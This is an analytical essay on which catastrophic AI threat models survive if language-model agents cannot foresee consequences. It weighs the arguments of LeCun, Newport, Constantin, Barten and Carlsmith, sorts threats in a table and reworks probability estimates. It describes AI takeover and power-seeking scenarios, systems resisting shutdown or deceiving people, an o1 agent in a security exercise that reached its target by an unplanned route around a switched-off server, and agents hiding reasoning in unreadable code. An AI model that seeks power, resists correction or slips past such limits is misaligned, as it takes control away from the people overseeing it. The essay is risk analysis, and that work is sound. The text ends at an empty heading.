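# Which catastrophic AI threats remain if new plans require simulating their consequences

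## The skeptic's premise and the threats it is applied to

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output can run code, send messages or spend money, and letting it work on a task over many steps. Some researchers fear that such agents, or their successors, could cause a catastrophe. In the best-known scenario, AI systems take control of the world from humans.

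One of several reasons skeptics give for doubting an AI takeover concerns planning. A takeover would be a high-stakes plan that nobody has carried out before. An agent could succeed, they argue, only by working out in advance what its untried actions would lead to, and agents built on language models cannot do this. The technical half of the argument owes most to Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He also dismisses the idea that AI threatens human existence. His stake is commercial as well as scientific. He left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), as Fortune reported in *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), and the company is developing an alternative to language models.

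Establishing whether the skeptics are right about language models does not settle what would follow for catastrophic risk if they were. Someone could agree that today's agents lack foresight and still expect a disaster that doesn't require it. A takeover might also seem unlikely to someone who thinks the agents do have foresight, for example because human defences are strong.

### The argument in steps

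Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, so an agent has no record of successful takeovers to learn from.
2. An agent that has only learned habits can repeat what worked before and recombine pieces of it.
3. Choosing well among untried actions requires predicting their results.
4. Agents built on language models cannot make such predictions.
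5. Therefore these agents cannot carry out a takeover.

The skeptic's premise (steps 3 and 4) is that novel plans require counterfactual simulation, which present AI agents lack. A plan is novel if an agent can't learn whether the whole sequence of actions would succeed, either from earlier examples or by trying it out. Counterfactual simulation means working out what an untried action would lead to before taking it.

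Step 4 is a claim about one technology at one time, and a new model could overturn it. Step 3 is more general and would apply to a human military commander as much as to a machine. The argument also needs an unstated assumption to reach its conclusion. Step 2 grants that a habit-driven agent can recombine what it has learned, and the written record is full of coups, frauds and break-ins. The skeptic therefore has to assume that combining the actions is the hard part. An agent may know how to enter a server, copy itself and deceive a clerk without knowing what order to do these things in or how its opponents will respond.

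LeCun argues for the third and fourth steps. In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, he said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He also defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks without prior training, which he says language models lack, as The Brown Daily Herald reported in *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). He called acting without prediction "a very bad way to produce an action" and said it might be dangerous, but he did not call it impossible. Step 3 includes the word "well" because an agent without foresight can still act, and sometimes succeed by luck.

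### World models and habits

In the lecture, LeCun defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and can "predict the next state of the world that will result from this action". In the lecture slides, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) adds that such a model is causal, meaning it predicts the outcome of an intervention, and that it leaves out most of the detail. In *AI for the Real World*, he gave an example to Gamble, an investor whose firm has backed AMI Labs. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction.

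Other people use the term "world model" differently. *From language models to world models*, an article by the French data-protection authority CNIL, separates two senses, understanding the world and predicting its future. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, has complained that a video generator, a physics engine and a language model improvising a game are all called world models. The skeptic's argument requires only the predictive sense. In this sense, an agent's world model is whatever in the agent lets it predict the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action, whether engineers built it as a separate component or it formed inside a network during training.

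Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the idea a compact form. An agent seldom sees the whole state of the world, so its model supplies

p(next observation | history, action),

the probability of each thing the agent might see next, given everything it has seen and done so far and the action it is considering. With such a model an agent can plan. It proposes a sequence of actions, runs them through the model one after another, and scores the predicted end state by its distance from the goal. It does the same for other sequences and picks the best. In the version that engineers call model predictive control, the agent then carries out only the first action, looks at the result and plans again, so that errors in its forecast do not pile up unnoticed.

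In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head can "try out various alternatives" and "conclude which is the best of them". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of world models to this passage.

A learned habit is a response that training has attached to a kind of situation. The agent produces it without predicting its consequences. In Zhu's notation the rule that selects actions, called a policy, is

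π(action | history, task),

the probability of each action given the history and the task. Nothing in the formula refers to an outcome. The most direct way to train a policy is to collect demonstrations and adjust the policy until it gives high probability to whatever the demonstrators did. Zhu points to the cost. The demonstrations have to cover a wide range of situations, the method has no explicit means of improving on the teachers, and a small mistake can carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations never showed, where it makes further mistakes. Zhu also warns against reading too much into the formula, because a policy that works well may have captured some of the world's dynamics implicitly. The method of training does not reveal whether a world model has formed inside.

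Psychologists drew the distinction in animals long before anyone applied it to software. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the standard test, in which experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food and then make the food unpalatable. An animal that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while one that presses out of habit, as tends to happen after long training, keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Dolan and Dayan treat goal-directed and habitual control as the ends of what is probably a spectrum, and the two can compete within one animal.

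### A corridor with a locked door

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with three doors. The north door opens straight into an archive, where delivering a parcel earns 10 points. The east door opens into a kitchen, where delivering a parcel earns 2. The west door leads to a staircase and, by a longer route, to the back of the archive. Two agents with the same experience take turns running the robot. Each has used the north door hundreds of times and the east door occasionally. Each has also gone through the west door once, without a parcel, and reached the back of the archive, earning nothing. This morning, the north door is locked.

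The first agent has stored scores of 10 for the north door, 2 for the east and 0 for the west, based on past rewards. It picks the door with the highest score and, after each attempt, moves that score halfway towards the reward it just received. It tries the north door three times and gets nothing, so the score falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The east door now has the highest score, so the agent takes its parcels to the kitchen from then on. It never goes west unless it sometimes picks a door at random.

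The second agent has stored where each door leads. After one failed attempt, it changes a single entry in its map to show that the north door now leads nowhere, then uses the map to evaluate all three doors again. North scores 0, east scores 2, and west scores 9, which is 10 points for the archive minus 1 for the longer walk. On its second attempt the agent goes west, even though that door has never earned it a reward, while the first agent is still trying the locked north door.

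The corridor is a simplified form of a detour problem in which a boulder blocks the short path through a maze. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* credits the problem to the psychologist Edward Tolman. The habit learner does badly there because it relies on stored values, which Kool (2018) describes as quick to look up but inflexible when the environment changes. Stored predictions can also be inflexible. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes simulated agents on Tolman's problem. One agent updated its record of where each move leads, recomputed its predictions and took the new shortest path on the first trial after it met the barrier. Another relied on predictions it had stored earlier and failed. Simulation in the skeptic's sense therefore means computing a new prediction when the facts change. A language model that gave nearly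 perfect directions in Manhattan seems to have lacked this ability, since Quanta Magazine reported that its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

But habits can be much broader than the first agent's. After training in a thousand corridors with locked doors, it might have learned to try the remaining doors one by one. It would then have reached the archive on its third attempt without predicting anything. Such a habit works because a wrong door wastes only a little time. The skeptic's argument is strongest where a wrong first move leaves no chance to try again, and a takeover against alert opponents looks like such a case.

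### A strong and a weak reading

Some of LeCun's statements support a strong reading of the claim that language-model agents cannot simulate consequences, and others support a weak one.

On the strong reading, the agents do not simulate at all. LeCun writes in his slides that language-model agents map a state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of what they do. A chatbot will readily describe what would happen if someone stepped into traffic. But LeCun argued in an interview, summarised by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, that such an answer reproduces patterns of language from the training data, whereas a person at the kerb simulates the approaching car.

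On the weak reading, the agents do simulate, but their predictions fail far from the training data. Zhu's account fits this reading. Text describes many actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to continue it can learn something about what causes what, but this training does not guarantee reliable predictions "under unfamiliar interventions or over long interaction horizons". Predictions may therefore fail because an action is unlike anything in the data or because the chain of consequences is long. For example, if a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a 20-step forecast right only about 36% of the time.

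LeCun sometimes comes close to this weaker claim. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that language models either lack understanding, memory, reasoning and planning or have them "in a very primitive way", but that they certainly cannot plan. He also makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is itself a kind of reasoning. In Seoul in October 2026, he repeated that language models do well in these two fields and that most of the real world is far harder to predict, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026). The exception matters for catastrophic risk because an agent can do a good deal of harm through software alone.

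On the strong reading, every language-model agent is a version of the first agent in the corridor, perhaps with far richer habits. On the weak reading, it is a version of the second agent, with a map that becomes unreliable beyond the rooms it knows. If the west door opened onto a wing that the second agent had never entered, it would have to guess from other staircases and archives.

Whether the premise rules out a given threat can therefore depend on the reading. The strong reading rules out a harm that requires foresight over a few familiar steps, but the weak one does not. Neither rules out a harm that requires no foresight. A single clear case of simulation inside a language model would refute the strong reading, whereas the weak reading depends on how far the model's predictions hold and how much further they would have to hold for a takeover.

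### Five threat models

A threat model describes who or what causes a catastrophe, by which steps, and with which abilities. The numbered argument concerns takeover, but people who worry about AI also consider other routes to catastrophe. The five threat models below can overlap. For example, a system might slowly gather resources and then use them to seize power.

- In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems seize control from humans in a short time and against human opposition. They might do it by disabling infrastructure, deceiving the people in charge or turning weapons on those who resist.
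- In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. No AI has planned this outcome, which comes about through many separate decisions to hand work and judgement over to machines.
- In *misuse*, people cause the harm deliberately and use AI to carry out or speed up their plan. The aim is theirs, for instance to release a pathogen or to cripple a power grid.
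- In *slow accumulation*, AI systems gather money, computing power or influence in small steps over a long time. Each gain may look harmless by itself, while the total gives the systems a position that humans can no longer easily undo.
- An *accident* is harm that neither the AI nor its users sought, and it follows from actions whose effects they did not foresee. An agent might, for example, shut down a system on which a hospital network depends while it carries out a routine repair.

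## The view that the premise removes the main catastrophic risk

The most reassuring response to the skeptic's premise is that the worst danger goes away if it is true. On this view, fears of extinction always rested on a machine that plans against humans. If today's agents can't plan, people can notice and repair the remaining harms, as they do with other dangerous technologies. The best-known defenders of this position each argue for only parts of it.

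### Why so much of the fear depends on a planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the best-known argument that a very capable AI would cause human extinction. He expects such an AI to get what it most wants, and he doesn't expect it to want humans to flourish. The AI would not have to hate people, and the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap and have nothing against the ants.

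Such a machine would still have to finish its projects while people tried to stop it. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any project. A machine that could work out the consequences of having them would therefore have a reason to seek them, whatever its final goal. The argument that an odd goal would lead to the death of the population depends on this ability.

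An opponent with foresight is also harder to defend against than a fault, because it can hide its preparations, strike when and where the defence is weakest, and plan for the response.

Accepting the premise could therefore change an estimate of the risk a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that someone settles on 15%, and attributes 12 of those percentage points to AI that plans against humans and 3 to everything else. If she becomes certain that AI can't plan, her estimate falls to 3%. If she is only 80% sure, a fifth of the 12 points remains, and her estimate is 2.4 + 3 = 5.4%. If she had attributed 10 of the 15 points to everything else, the premise would have left most of the risk in place.

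Around the end of 2025, The Decoder reported on a public debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind. In its paraphrase, LeCun holds that today's language models pose no existential threat because they can't truly plan, and that danger arises only if systems become autonomous. Brown was more worried and warned of systems that develop their own goals and deceive people.

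### Why present systems might not count as planners

The two men also disagreed about what predicting text can produce. LeCun argued that the method suits language because a dictionary is finite, whereas nobody can list every way a physical scene might continue. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, roughly 10^14 bytes. The child has a working grasp of gravity, but he said robots still can't clear a dinner table. Brown replied that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data and seem to develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. Both examples come from mathematics, one of the two fields where LeCun already concedes that language models do well, so they don't settle whether the models can foresee events in the physical world.

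In the New Yorker article *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, Newport (2024) had traced the same weakness to a lack of simulation more than a year earlier. The article discusses a puzzle that Microsoft researchers set for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked it to change one number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106, and it got the answer wrong. The total has to rise by 14, which is two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. Someone who sees this has tried out the change mentally before writing it down.

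In a blog post about the article, Newport concluded that language models of any size can't perform "true planning", because their design gives them no way to go back and explore alternatives. The puzzle alone can't support so broad a claim, since it shows only that one model failed at a piece of arithmetic, and Brown could soon point to successors that did far harder mathematics. The claim depends instead on Newport's description of the architecture.

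He extended the argument to agents in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast episode of November 2025. He pointed out that inside an agent, an ordinary human-written program repeatedly calls the language model and carries out its suggestions. He said there are "no intentions" and "no plans."

Newport's test case was one Yudkowsky had used. In a security exercise, an agent running on OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and copy a file, but somebody had forgotten to switch the server on. The agent found another opening and started the server from outside, with a startup command that also copied the file. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people already struggle to control AI. Newport answers that many web pages describe this kind of workaround, and that the model was probably continuing a kind of document it had learned from.

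Even if Newport is right about the cause, the agent still got out and took the file. He accepts that unpredictable agents can do damage, and compares them to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back, which may wreck the television without meaning to. He advises being careful about which tools an agent can use, which would be sound advice whether or not the agent had intentions.

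The essayist Sarah Constantin tied the missing ability more directly to extinction. In "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", published in April 2023, she argued that agency requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions, and therefore a model of the world and a grasp of cause and effect. It also requires a goal that survives changes in the agent's concepts. A machine seeking gold, for example, would have to keep that goal after learning a better theory of what gold is, whereas a chess program that has learned the game in one format generally can't transfer its knowledge to another. Constantin thought that nobody knew how to build such a machine and that it was more than ten years away. The Deep Dish paraphrases her as saying that agency is what makes humans so powerful and dangerous. A system without agency might solve hard problems and still not be dangerous in that way.

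### How long the reassurance lasts

Constantin withdrew most of this argument about a year later in *Rethinking AI*, which she wrote around the end of May 2024. She said that she no longer stood by the essay as written, and that she now expected the industry to create, sooner or later, minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

Her stated reasons have more to do with people and money than with any discovery about language models. She had assumed that companies wouldn't pay to train robots in the physical world, that researchers with unconventional ideas would get no funding, and that anyone insightful enough to supply the missing ingredient would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea. Then the robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million, its competitor Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million, and she met capable people who wanted to build general AI.

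Two of her doubts remain. The first is that inventing drugs or hardware takes experiments, however much a model has read, because papers and manuals contain too little of the necessary information for an invention to work on the first try. The second is about agency, which she thinks may include awareness of one's own existence, though she admits that she doesn't fully understand what it is. She wrote that an AI would need agency before it could robustly pursue "self-protection" or "accruing resources", and she did not think that any model of the time had it. This second doubt is an impression of the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

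Constantin retracted her view because she stopped expecting machines to remain unable to plan, not because she came to think that a machine without foresight could seize power. Her first essay had already granted that a machine with goals of its own would be hard to make safe.

LeCun's reassurance would also stop applying if AI systems learned to plan. He thinks language models are safe because they can't, but his own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that can. He does not expect the company to succeed quickly. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. If the company does succeed, he has a separate proposal for keeping its systems safe. According to The Decoder, he wants engineers to build such systems around hard-coded goals, with guardrails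 that block particular actions, much as evolved inhibitions restrain people. The skeptic's premise does not support this proposal, because the premise is false for systems that can plan.

In 2024, Newport also thought the protection might not last. In a blog post, he asked whether the limits of language models keep people safe from a real HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*. He answered, "Not necessarily," because engineers were already combining language models with other programs that can simulate the future.

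By November 2025 he was more dismissive. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* he compared debates about containing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. One reader, who described himself as an "LLM-skeptical superintelligence safety researcher", agreed with him about language models but rejected his conclusion. The reader argued that twenty years is ample time for researchers to develop several new kinds of AI, and that people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

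### From "no adversary" to "recoverable"

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. For the near future he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He considers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, typical of what is coming. He blames such harms on reckless experiments and calls them "entirely avoidable".

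This suggests a longer chain of reasoning when combined with LeCun's and Constantin's arguments. The chain is a reconstruction, since none of the three states all of it.

1. Most of the probability of extinction comes from AI that plans against humans.
2. Present AI cannot plan, so that part of the probability disappears.
3. The harms that remain have no planning adversary behind them.
4. People can notice such harms, correct them and adapt before the damage becomes permanent.
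5. The remaining work therefore belongs to ordinary safety engineering and policy.

The third step is too broad because the premise rules out foresight only in machines. Someone who uses AI to attack a power grid can still plan in secret and prepare for the response, so misuse involves an adversary who plans. The step applies better to accidents and to slow social changes that nobody intends.

Even for those harms, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. People can recover from a harm only if they notice it in time, are able and willing to act, and can still undo the damage. The absence of an adversary makes the harm easier to notice, because nobody is hiding it on purpose. It helps less with the will to act, since people who profit from a harmful practice will defend it. It doesn't affect whether the damage can be undone. A virus released by mistake can spread without anyone planning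 it, and correcting the mistake doesn't reverse the deaths it caused.

Some problems that involve no adversary get solved, and others persist. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer has begun to recover. Scientists have also understood for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the world still emits it in enormous quantities. Fossil fuels are harder to replace because nearly every industry depends on them, whereas replacing chlorofluorocarbons was cheap and involved only a few industries.

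A reader of Newport's September essay objected that swarms of agents could exploit small flaws in banking or communications systems faster than humans could fix them. The reader offers no measurements, but Newport's argument needs to compare how fast damage spreads with how fast people can repair it. If damage spreads in hours and repairs take weeks, the harm could be serious even if nobody intended it. In Newport's favour, most cyberattacks leave the people who can rebuild the system alive and able to work. This makes recovery from a software failure more plausible than recovery from a pandemic, unless the failure lasts long enough to interrupt supplies of food, water or medicine.

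Of the three, Newport comes closest to supplying the missing argument, but his argument is about prevention. A harm that someone could have avoided causing may still be impossible to undo, as when a careless smoker starts a fire that destroys a house. This distinction is especially important because Newport considers the leading companies incapable of reform and calls for outside intervention. If that intervention fails, the avoidable harms will happen, and he gives no reason to think that people could reverse them.

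LeCun's guardrails are preventive too, and he has warned that agents acting without prediction might be dangerous. He also fears a slow harm that requires no planning by AI. In his debate with Brown, he said that a handful of companies in the United States and China could come to own the systems through which everyone gets information. His remedy is a wide variety of open systems, which would help prevent a monopoly, but The Decoder reports no proposal from him for breaking one up. Constantin gives no argument for recoverability in *Rethinking AI*, where she says she doesn't yet know what to expect from artificial general intelligence.

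A defender of the view could also point out that pandemics, famines and financial crashes have killed or ruined millions of people without anyone planning them, and that the survivors rebuilt each time. This record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster that left no survivors. It is also better evidence that unplanned disasters won't cause extinction than that they won't cause other catastrophes. People can rebuild after a plague if enough of them survive and are free to act. But if people gradually lost their influence over the economy and the state, they could all survive and still be unable to reverse the change.

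## The view that the premise only shortens the list of threats

Someone can accept the skeptic's premise but find it less reassuring than the skeptic does. On this view, the premise removes the threats that require a machine to work out an untried plan, and leaves the others about as likely as before. How much safer this makes the world depends on how much of the danger came from the threats it removed.

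Otto Barten revised his views in a similar way in *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* (2025), although he based the change on different limits of language models. He works at the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware that AI could end humanity, so he had no obvious interest in downplaying the danger.

### Barten's revision

Barten had long considered loss of control over AI the most likely route to human extinction. In the post, he asked whether agents built on language models could cause it. He assumed that developers would eventually stop the models from making things up and get the agents to work properly, an assumption LeCun would not accept. He concluded that such agents might still take over, but that this was much less likely than a takeover by a more powerful kind of AI.

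His main reason was that language-model agents seemed to him to level off at roughly the ability of a smart human. He thought this could "probably rule out" Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios, in which an AI invents new science, such as nanobots, and gains an advantage that nobody can counter. If the agents did make discoveries, he expected them to do so slowly and under supervision, and to report the results to people.

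He also doubted that a language model could rapidly improve itself. Training a new version takes weeks or months and a great deal of hardware, so people would probably have to agree to it. He thought AI companies had changed their aims, too. Around 2020, by his account, people working on general AI implied that they would let a benevolent system take charge, whereas most companies now try to build models that don't have that goal. He saw a language model "more as an imitator than a completely independent thinker", and hoped that nobody could turn an imitator into a system that seeks to take over without training a new model from scratch, which few organisations can afford. He left open whether an agent could pursue a harmful course consistently over many steps.

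Barten still worries about AI in general and still wants regulation. He expects someone to invent a kind of AI that has the human brain's remaining advantages, and he moved part of his estimated risk to that kind of AI.

Barten's case rests on a ceiling and on imitation, and he doesn't discuss simulation itself. Imitation is close to learned habit, but the ceiling is a different limit and rules out different takeovers. An agent under the ceiling could be as clever as a smart human and might plan a coup, as many people of ordinary intelligence have. The skeptic's premise would rule out that coup if there were only one chance to carry it out. The premise is less of an obstacle to inventing a weapon, because an agent in an automated laboratory could try thousands of compounds and keep whatever worked. For that threat, Barten's ceiling offers more reassurance than the premise does.

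Barten said that his argument did not cover "vastly improved" language models. One reader called this a "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which means protecting a general claim by declaring that the counterexamples don't count. The reader pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the dangerous agents think in an internal code that people can't read. The reader also noted that language models have uneven abilities, since they won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but have trouble with long documents. Barten agreed about the unevenness, but wasn't convinced that all of their abilities would rise above the level a takeover requires.

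The objection considerably weakens the case for a ceiling. Barten was describing the models of 2025, and if improved versions don't count, his description is weak evidence of what companies will build next. In later comments under the name otto.barten, he offered a reason to expect a ceiling that depends less on any particular model. Building AI takes algorithms, computing power and data, and a system that rewrites itself improves only the algorithms. Its progress might therefore stop at a level set by the other two, perhaps far below superintelligence. This argument supports some ceiling but doesn't establish how high it would be.

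The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that language agents make loss of control less likely, but for nearly the opposite reason. These agents store their goals in ordinary language and make and update plans, so people can predict them much as they predict one another. This argument relies on people being able to read the agents' plans, so a skeptic who says the agents don't plan can't simply add it to the premise.

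### Four questions for sorting threats

Barten has since helped build a tool that comes close to a sorting test. The Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI announced it in January 2026 in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*. The tool tracks AI systems' scores on nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, hacking and long-term planning, and matches those capabilities to takeover scenarios.

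Someone who accepts the skeptic's premise could rule out the scenarios that require long-horizon planning. On TakeOverBench, this would eliminate the scenario in which several AI systems in powerful positions collude, which requires planning as well as political strategy and an awareness of their own situation. The scenario in which an AI takes over by improving itself would remain, because TakeOverBench lists only AI development as a required capability. An agent might learn that skill by trial and error, since developers can test and score each new version. If one of those versions could foresee the results of its actions, the premise would no longer be true.

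Which threats remain therefore depends on both the machine's capabilities and how each threat unfolds, particularly whether anything can substitute for the foresight the machine lacks. Four questions help determine this.

*Who conceives the plan?* A person who works out what to do and uses AI for some of the steps can supply the foresight.

*Can each step be learned from feedback?* An agent that sends fraudulent emails finds out within days which wording gets replies. It can improve without predicting anything, as long as the results are recorded.

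An AI can use repeated attempts instead of foresight when failure does it little harm, as the robot did when it tried one door after another. It can't do this when a plan must work the first time because failure would alert an opponent who can switch the AI off.

Some harms might arise without any one agent planning them, through many agents that each see only their own part. Similarly, a large city gets its bread every morning although no baker, miller or driver plans the whole supply.

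Someone who thinks the premise only shortens the list would sort the five threats roughly as follows. Several of the entries are open to challenge.

| Threat | Who conceives the plan? | Can each step be learned from feedback? | Must it work the first time? | Must one agent hold the whole plan in view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI | No, nobody has tried the decisive steps | Yes | Yes |
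| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | Yes | No | No |
| Misuse | People | Mostly, and people can help with the rest | Sometimes | Yes, but a person can do it |
| Slow accumulation | Nobody needs to | Yes | No | No |
| Accident | Nobody | Yes, for the task that leads to the harm | No | No |

This view removes only sudden takeover, because that is the only threat in which nothing can substitute for the machine's foresight. Misuse remains because people do the planning. Gradual disempowerment remains because, according to Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, it results from ordinary decisions to replace people with AI. Accidents remain because the agent never aims at the harm, and small ones might add up, as in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of risks that accumulate until a society can no longer absorb them.

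The rows for sudden takeover and slow accumulation are the most open to dispute. If AI systems could seize control through a series of improvised moves, the sudden takeover row would be wrong and the premise would remove nothing from the list. Slow accumulation might need more foresight than the table indicates once people notice it and try to take the money or computing power back. The table also marks each threat as either ruled out or remaining, although the premise could rule out one version of a threat and leave another.

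### Whose worries the premise would ease

Researchers do not agree on which threats belong on the list. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are jointly reviewing the published threat models, and in *Solving the Right Problem* they write that the field lacks a consolidated overview. A related call, *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, describes "major disagreement" among leading researchers about how AI could cause extinction. It associates takeover by a self-improving system with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and gradual disempowerment with Kulveit.

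The premise would therefore greatly reassure Yudkowsky but change little for Kulveit. It might not reassure many AI company leaders either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked in private worried most that somebody would use AI to help create a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. These conversations were informal, and Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. The scenario is a form of misuse, which the table shows would remain a threat under the premise.

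Structured surveys of experts also cover a wide range of risks. MIT Sloan reported that researchers asked a panel to judge 24 domains of AI risk between 2025 and 2030, over several rounds of questions. A panel member who accepted the skeptic's premise would have to reconsider some of those judgements but could keep others.

### The effect on one estimate

To judge how much of the risk remains, we need an estimate that shows where planning contributes to it, not just a count of the remaining threats. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) provides such an estimate. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

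Carlsmith considers only AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans "on the basis of models of the world". Their models are accurate enough to predict what gaining and keeping power would lead to. A system with this last property would apply counterfactual simulation to power. It could judge as well as a person what would follow if it kept people from switching it off, and it would use that judgement in its plans.

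He then splits the catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
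4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Now suppose that the skeptic's premise persuades someone to lower the chance that anyone can build such systems from 65% to 20%, and to leave the rest alone. The result is

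0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6%. More than two thirds of the estimated risk has gone.

The 20% is only an illustration. The premise is about present agents, but Carlsmith's 65% covers every kind of AI that anyone might build before 2070, including the systems that AMI Labs is working on. To lower the estimate to 20%, a skeptic has to doubt future systems as well. Carlsmith could imagine a figure somewhat lower than his own, but he thought that anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

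His definition of planning raises a second difficulty for the skeptic. Whatever its internal mechanism, a system counts as a planner if it comes close enough to choosing actions by their predicted results that people can forecast its behaviour by assuming it does. MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, counts as a planner, but a thermostat doesn't. He also notes that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so a behaviour built from rules of thumb can still be planning. LeCun's claim that language-model agents map situations directly to actions would therefore not lower the 65% by itself. The skeptic also has to show that these agents fail where a planner would succeed.

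In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the six steps. Even if he had become certain that people could build such systems, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about something else. If he had kept the 65%, lowering it to 20% would cut a 10% estimate to about 3.1%. The premise would remove the same proportion of the risk as before, but twice as much would remain.

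All these figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith put low and high values into his own six steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The fall from 5.1% to 1.6% is smaller than either of those ranges.

### What the 5% never included

Both figures estimate only part of the danger from AI. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for attempts to seize power that don't fit his six steps, including attempts by systems that fall short of his definition. He leaves out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which a system with faulty goals destroys humanity's prospects without seeking power. Most of the threats that stay in the table are therefore not part of the 5%, so lowering that figure gives no information about how large they are.

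Carlsmith does give a reason to think that unintended harms are smaller without a power-seeking machine. A melted-down nuclear plant does terrible damage, but the contamination isn't trying to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity's future. LeCun, Newport and Constantin needed an argument of this kind to show that people could recover from the remaining harms. If Carlsmith is right, the threats left in the table might add up to much less than the one removed from it.

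The argument is strong for many accidents, because people can usually turn off a faulty system that doesn't resist. It doesn't apply to misuse, where people may resist on the system's behalf. Carlsmith himself says pathogens and computer viruses are closer to a power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, since they copy themselves, although they lack its intelligence. The argument also doesn't cover harm that people can see but can't undo. Barten gives the example of biodiversity loss, which he suspects even the best possible technology could not reverse. He thinks societies learn by trial and error and can keep doing so while their mistakes stay "small and slow enough" to correct.

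Multiplying six probabilities may also make the danger look smaller than it is. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining. One could equally ask what it would take to make catastrophe very unlikely. If there are several separate routes to disaster, safety then has many conditions, because humanity has to avoid every route and closing one doesn't close the rest.

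### When one of two threats disappears

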